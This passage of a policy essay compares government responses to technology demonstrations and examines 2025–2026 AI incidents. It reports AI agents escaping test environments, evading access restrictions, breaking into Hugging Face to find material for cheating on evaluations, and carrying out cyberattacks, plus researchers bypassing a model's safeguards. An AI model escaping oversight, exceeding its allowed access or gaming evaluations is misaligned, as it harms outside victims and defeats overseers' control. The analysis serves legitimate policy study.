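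The halt lasted until December 2017, when the health department replaced it with case-by-case review. By early 2019 reviewers had approved further work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. Biden's government issued a broader policy in May 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for such dangerous experiments and to write a replacement policy within 120 days, a deadline they missed. By 2025 the politics had changed, because many Americans, including Trump, believed that a laboratory accident in China had caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

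### Why some responses came quickly and some lasted

The table compares how long each government took to respond, counting from the end of the Lee match, the launch of ChatGPT or Fouchier's talk in Malta.

| Demonstration and government | Early official act | First binding commitment or rule | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, South Korea | Funding announcement, 2 days | Public spending only | The spending, which grew |
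| AlphaGo, China | AI action plan, 2 months | National plan directing ministries, 16 months | Targets up to 2030 |
| ChatGPT, United States | White House meeting with company heads, 5 months | Duty to report on the largest models, 11 months | The testing institute, under a new name |
| ChatGPT, European Union | Parliament's amendments, 6 months | Duties on model developers, 32 months | The duties |
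| H5N1, United States | Advice to journals, 3 months | Review of funded research, 6 months | Oversight of funding, under changing rules |

In nearly every case, officials drew on a proposal or programme that already existed, as Kingdon's account predicts. The main exception is the Bletchley summit, where governments had no treaty ready to adopt and signed a declaration instead.

The quick responses came from officials and agencies that could act on their own authority, such as a president with a budget, a privacy regulator or an agency that funds research. Legislatures took years. A president can easily cancel a measure that a predecessor signed alone, while changing the EU's law requires agreement among the institutions that passed it. South Korea's spending, however, was both fast and lasting. Companies and researchers who receive public money have strong reason to defend it, whereas a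 restriction mainly creates opponents.

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading company did so, although flu researchers had agreed to stop. The flu researchers were a small group, many of whom relied on the same government funder, and they could expect harsher rules if they refused. The AI companies had private investors and feared falling behind one another.

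These cases can't show how often demonstrations change policy, because they are well known partly for the responses they provoked. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 and the release of GPT-3 in 2020 also surprised many people, but neither led to a comparable burst of government activity.

The cases differ most in whether demonstrations led governments to restrict a technology or promote it. A government that thinks it is behind tends to treat a demonstration as a reason to develop the technology faster. Singer and Sheehan find that China's government has shifted between prioritizing control and growth, depending on how it rates the country's technology and economy. In April 2023 China's internet regulator published strict draft rules for chatbots, then softened them considerably before they took effect that August. France and Germany resisted the EU's rules for AI models out of a similar fear of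 falling behind. The bird flu experiments put no such pressure on governments, because none of them stood to lose an industry if another country made the virus spread between ferrets first.

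## Which AI warnings of 2025 and 2026 led to action?

Between November 2025 and July 2026, AI companies and security firms disclosed at least five incidents in which an AI system carried out most of a cyberattack or escaped from a test. The first four seem to have drawn little response from American officials. The fifth, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, led to letters, investigations, bills and a lawsuit, but no new federal law as of early December 2026.

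### Warnings that drew little response

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to do 80–90% of the work in several successful cyber operations. The news made front pages, but the press had moved on by the new year. The August 2026 Digital Spirits essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes Washington's biggest response as a sleepy congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

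The incident that did the most measurable harm was in Mexico, where an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT between December 2025 and February 2026 to break into nine government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. AI did about three-quarters of the work. The details came from little-known security firms, not from Anthropic. In May, one of these firms, Dragos, reported that Claude had also identified a Mexican water utility's control systems as a target, although the attacker had not set out to attack them.

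In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. The disclosure was deep inside a 244-page system card, the developer's description of a model's abilities and risks. No harm seems to have resulted. On 1 July the security firm Sysdig described an extortion operation called JadePuffer, apparently the first on record in which AI ran the attacks from start to finish. Digital Spirits suggests that even most people who work on AI policy missed it.

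The essay doesn't count articles, hearings or official statements, and it covers mainly Washington, so its ranking of what people ignored is one observer's impression. It also omits a warning that led to action. In June 2026 the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, getting the model to identify security flaws and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

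### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarises OpenAI's August technical report on the incident. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, saw some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached a customer of another company, a user's account at a third, and parts of OpenAI's own systems. The agents stole much less from the outside victims than was stolen in the Mexico theft.

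Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it suspected an AI agent acting alone. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the agent was its own. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had noticed only after someone notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*. An OpenAI spokesperson then called the incident "unprecedented" and an important moment for AI safety, in a statement quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The press was already calling it a "warning shot", and Fortune asked within a day of the admission whether regulation would follow, in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

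Experts disagreed about what the incident was a warning of. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objected that people had deliberately switched off safeguards and told the system to attack, so talk of a rogue AI deflected some criticism from the company. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies cybersecurity at Georgetown University, said the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations. The two views are compatible because OpenAI removed the guardrails and asked the agents to hack, but nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face.

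| Incident | Harm | Who announced it | Coverage | Official response in the US | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hacking campaign, reported November 2025 | Several successful intrusions | Anthropic, in its own report | Front pages, but brief | One hearing, shared with other subjects | None known |
| Mexican agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | Hundreds of millions of stolen records | Security firms | Little | None known | None known |
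| Mythos Preview's escape, April 2026 | None known | Anthropic, inside a long document | Little | None known | None known |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Four code repositories and some internal data | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Heavy, for months | Letters, investigations, hearings, bills, a lawsuit | No new federal law by 2 December |

### July and August: letters and a bill

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). In an emergency, such as a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. A company that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a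 day.

As introduced, the bill probably wouldn't have covered the break-in that drew attention to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The sponsors may have drafted the bill to address a different danger and introduced it when people were paying attention, which is how policy usually gets made, according to John Kingdon's theory.

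On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling him in for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve all its data about the incident. Later that month Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI.

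After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reviewed its records and found three cases in which its models had left a test and hacked outsiders. Meta disclosed a similar incident on 6 August.

### September: calls for restraint and a voluntary accord

Official activity increased in September, though the break-in was only part of the reason. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must slow the development of their models. He warned that rogue agents could take over the internet, perhaps in as little as six months. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). That night David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote,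 their campaign was just a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect them from competitors.

Trump called the efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" two days later, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Several senators, including some Republicans, disagreed with him. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican Josh Hawley, who had just opened an investigation into the break-in, and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

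The Senate passed none of these bills. The bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill backed by the Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley promoted a forthcoming bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. This put him at odds with much of his party (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

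OpenAI had meanwhile stopped training and testing its most capable models. The pause followed an incident on 20 September, not the July break-in. An internal agent with a research task got around restrictions on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Pauses Training Of Its Most Capable Models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring caught it within about 15 minutes. The incident was minor, but it weakens Cools's explanation as a general account, because nobody had told this agent to hack anything or test the company's defences.

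On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It wasn't legally binding, but it left open the possibility of turning the promises into law later. The week before, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though Trump said he didn't want to cooperate much.

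### California's lawsuit and the position in December

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under existing state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI officials had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says the state also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

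On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with proposals for Congress that included compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next. The proposals would also let the government block training or release. Sacks again called this regulatory capture, because such rules have fixed costs that large companies can absorb but makers of small custom models can't. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summed up the position on 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, as "no new laws, no real enforcement."

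| Step | Date in 2026 | Legal force by early December |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | None; a bill in committee |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July | None; an open letter |
| House subcommittee and state attorneys general write to OpenAI | 3 August | Not new rules, but a step towards investigations |
| Alabama's subpoena | August | Binding, but only a demand for information |
| OpenAI's training pause | September | None; the company's own decision |
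| White House accord | 29 September | None; voluntary |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | Undecided; a judge could order changes |
| Amodei's legislative plan | 30 November | None; a proposal |

This could change soon. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends, and in January he joins the leadership of a House that Democrats will control. But supporters of federal rules disagree about whether those rules should limit state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, would have barred states from adding certain obligations of their own, and Lieu has said he would reject federal standards that prevent states from setting stricter ones. In November one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand, but she hadn't published the text by the end of the month.

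### Why did this warning get through?

Digital Spirits argues that little about the break-in was new, because models had already escaped from tests, attacked real targets and worked without human direction. It says the July incident was different because it made a good story and because a company with authority announced that it mattered. No company made such an announcement about the Mexican attacks, and readers had to search for information about the Mythos escape.

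The essay's own first example fits this explanation poorly. Anthropic published a dedicated report on the Chinese hacking campaign, and newspapers put it on their front pages. That warning had a dramatic story and an authoritative messenger, but it led only to a hearing. The June export controls also fit poorly, because the government imposed binding restrictions over a technical finding that had no victim and little story. Story and messenger may explain which warnings people talk about, but they do much less to explain which ones lead to binding action.

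OpenAI also had little choice about speaking up, since Hugging Face had gone public five days earlier. Its July statement was probably more persuasive because OpenAI was admitting what its own agents had done during its own test, whereas in November 2025 Anthropic was describing what foreign hackers had done with its product.

Autonomy alone doesn't explain the response to the Hugging Face break-in. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system planning and carrying out such an attack, and people did direct the attacks in Mexico and the Chinese campaign. But JadePuffer apparently needed no human direction, and it attracted almost no notice. Doing something nobody had asked for doesn't explain the response either, because Mythos Preview had done that in April. The Hugging Face break-in seems to have been the first widely known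 case in which an AI system did something nobody had asked for and harmed an outsider as a result.

Severity explains very little if it means harm already done, because the Mexican attacks should then have drawn by far the largest response. It explains more if it means the skill the AI showed. Digital Spirits concedes in a footnote that OpenAI's model showed a more serious hacking ability than Anthropic's models had in their escapes, which may be partly why officials concentrated on OpenAI. The break-in was therefore more novel than the essay's main argument implies.

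People also tend to respond more to a victim they can identify, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was good at getting attention. He asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to build cyber defences and said an unprecedented event deserved an "unprecedented response", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The people whose data was in the hundreds of millions of Mexican records had no such spokesman. The records were also in another country, so American attorneys general could not reasonably be expected to act on them.

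Who was responsible may have mattered more than who was harmed. An attorney general can't do much about a Chinese state hacking group or an unknown thief, but can subpoena OpenAI and sue it. The letters, the investigations, the lawsuit and Hawley's liability proposal fit this explanation well, since all are ways of holding a company responsible. But it doesn't explain everything, because Anthropic and Meta were also responsible for their models' escapes and nobody has sued them over it. Those cases came to light when officials were already pursuing OpenAI, and OpenAI had ignored a warning from its own monitoring tool on 27 June.

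The remaining explanation is that incidents accumulated until the one in July prompted action. Much was already under way before then. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from June. Amodei had been complaining since at least June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over harm to consumers. More incidents followed, and California's complaint relies on a series of them. But accumulation will always seem to explain the latest event in a series, because all the others came before it.

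There are too few cases to separate these explanations properly, but a combination fits better than story and messenger alone: an AI system harmed an American company without being told to, another American company was plainly responsible, and the groundwork for a response already existed. If officials responded just as strongly to a similar incident with a dull announcement, presentation would look less important than Digital Spirits suggests.

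The response stopped short of legislation, and the main reasons seem to be that the president opposed it, that he believed the United States would lose its lead over China, and that Congress rarely agrees on anything large. In September Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". He said this two months after the break-in, so he can't have thought the break-in was one. The reporters gave the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 as examples of Washington acting quickly. In both, millions of Americans could already see the damage.

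### Is there a fire alarm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that people should not wait for an event that makes everyone take advanced AI seriously. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts from an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students were filling in questionnaires when smoke began to enter the room. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it, but only 10% did when two other people working for the experimenters ignored the smoke.

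In Yudkowsky's interpretation, smoke is evidence of a fire, but people fear looking foolish if only they react. A fire alarm may be weaker evidence than smoke, since most alarms are drills or mistakes, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He expected plenty of evidence before artificial general intelligence arrived, but no equivalent of the alarm. Experts would keep disagreeing, and after each new result people could still say that it was decades away.

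The first four incidents fit this picture quite well. So does the president's use of the word "conspiracy" in September, because a real alarm would have made that word harder for him to use. But the heads of four competing laboratories publicly agreed, within nine hours, that they ought to slow down. If embarrassment were the obstacle, their agreement should have removed much of it. The remaining resistance came from people who weren't embarrassed. Sacks and Trump thought slowing down would help China or protect large companies, and an alarm would not change either belief.

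Another reply is that a government or a group of companies could build the equivalent of a fire alarm by agreeing in advance that a certain test result will trigger a certain response. Nobody would then have to argue about whether it was time to react. Digital Spirits makes a related point, that useful warnings are things people engineer. But the people who made the agreement would still have to honour it when doing so required sacrifices. The disagreement over what counts as an AI system evading shutdown suggests that they would also argue about whether the agreed test result had occurred.

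### Will opinion turn once AI seems to act for itself?

Some people who worry about AI are more hopeful that public opinion will change suddenly. They argue that today's attitudes are a poor guide to future ones, because most people are judging a chatbot that waits for a question and has no lasting aims. Few have pictured a machine that pursues its own goals, and those who have tend to find it alarming. They think that once such a machine plainly exists, a few frightened people will frighten others, and opinion could turn within weeks, as it did about COVID-19 in early 2020.

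The events of July 2026 partly tested this argument, with mixed results. Agents pursued an aim of their own for days. By September, liberals were much more worried about extinction than in 2023, but conservatives were not, and several broader polls hardly changed. A defender of the argument can fairly call the test weak, because nearly everyone learned of the agents from the news, whereas COVID-19 closed their schools and workplaces. But the argument then makes a different prediction, that opinion will shift only once people feel harm from AI in their own lives, and that seeing that AI can act for itself won't be enough.

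The party divide is a bigger problem for this view. Opinion about COVID-19 moved quickly at first, before the parties had settled on different positions. People now have positions on AI to defend, so a frightening incident could push them further apart.

### Habituation, false alarms and interested messengers

Frequent warnings may stop working, because people who hear every month that the world may end, and see each time that it hasn't, will eventually stop listening. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with the AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability.

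Institutions don't necessarily get used to repeated warnings as individuals do. OpenAI's staff did not act on the warning of 27 June, but the company stopped training its most capable models after the September incident, in which an agent merely talked to a chatbot. A company that had grown used to such incidents would have kept training. OpenAI may also have paused for the sake of appearances, since Altman had just endorsed a slowdown and the White House meeting was approaching. California's lawyers presented the incidents together as evidence of a pattern, which they couldn't have done with only one.

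False alarms are a related worry. If March 2027 passes quietly, Amodei's warning of an internet takeover "as soon as" six months away will be widely quoted. The standard reply is that false alarms are worth tolerating. If a precaution costs a hundredth as much as the disaster it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%, and someone who acts at exactly that threshold will act needlessly 99 times out of 100. The arithmetic is right, but the approach works only if people still respond to the hundredth alarm. They are more likely to if the person raising it gives a probability. "Could be as soon as six months" can't be scored as right or wrong, so it does little to build a track record.

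The last worry is that the people giving the warnings have something to gain. Altman was in Washington that July pushing for the quick release of a model that had just taken part in the break-in. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* mentions a theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind an open letter about slowing AI. Digital Spirits advises relying on good messengers, but the authority that helps a company's warning get noticed also gives people a reason to distrust it.

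Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is partly about motive, and in September he proposed a test of that part by challenging the companies to slow down without being forced to. They did so to some extent. OpenAI paused training. By the end of November, Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, VandeHei and Allen report. Sacks repeated the charge anyway. He wasn't necessarily moving the goalposts, because he had said only what a failure to slow down would prove, and six weeks is a short delay. But he should say how long a delay would change his mind.

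His other claim, that fixed costs fall hardest on small developers, could be true whatever Amodei's motives are. Lawmakers could solve much of that problem by exempting small developers. The Kill Switch Act applies only to systems that cost over $100 million to train, and if an operator offers such a system to others, the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. But AI safety advocates have long pointed out that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove the safeguards.

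A warning that benefits the person giving it can still be true. The best evidence that OpenAI's warning was sincere is that it hurt the company. OpenAI published findings that its own staff had missed warnings, delayed a model and is now defending itself in court over the incident. Outsiders could also check much of the story because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently. Noah (2026) argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that the government should regulate AI but should not let Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules, which seems the sensible conclusion.
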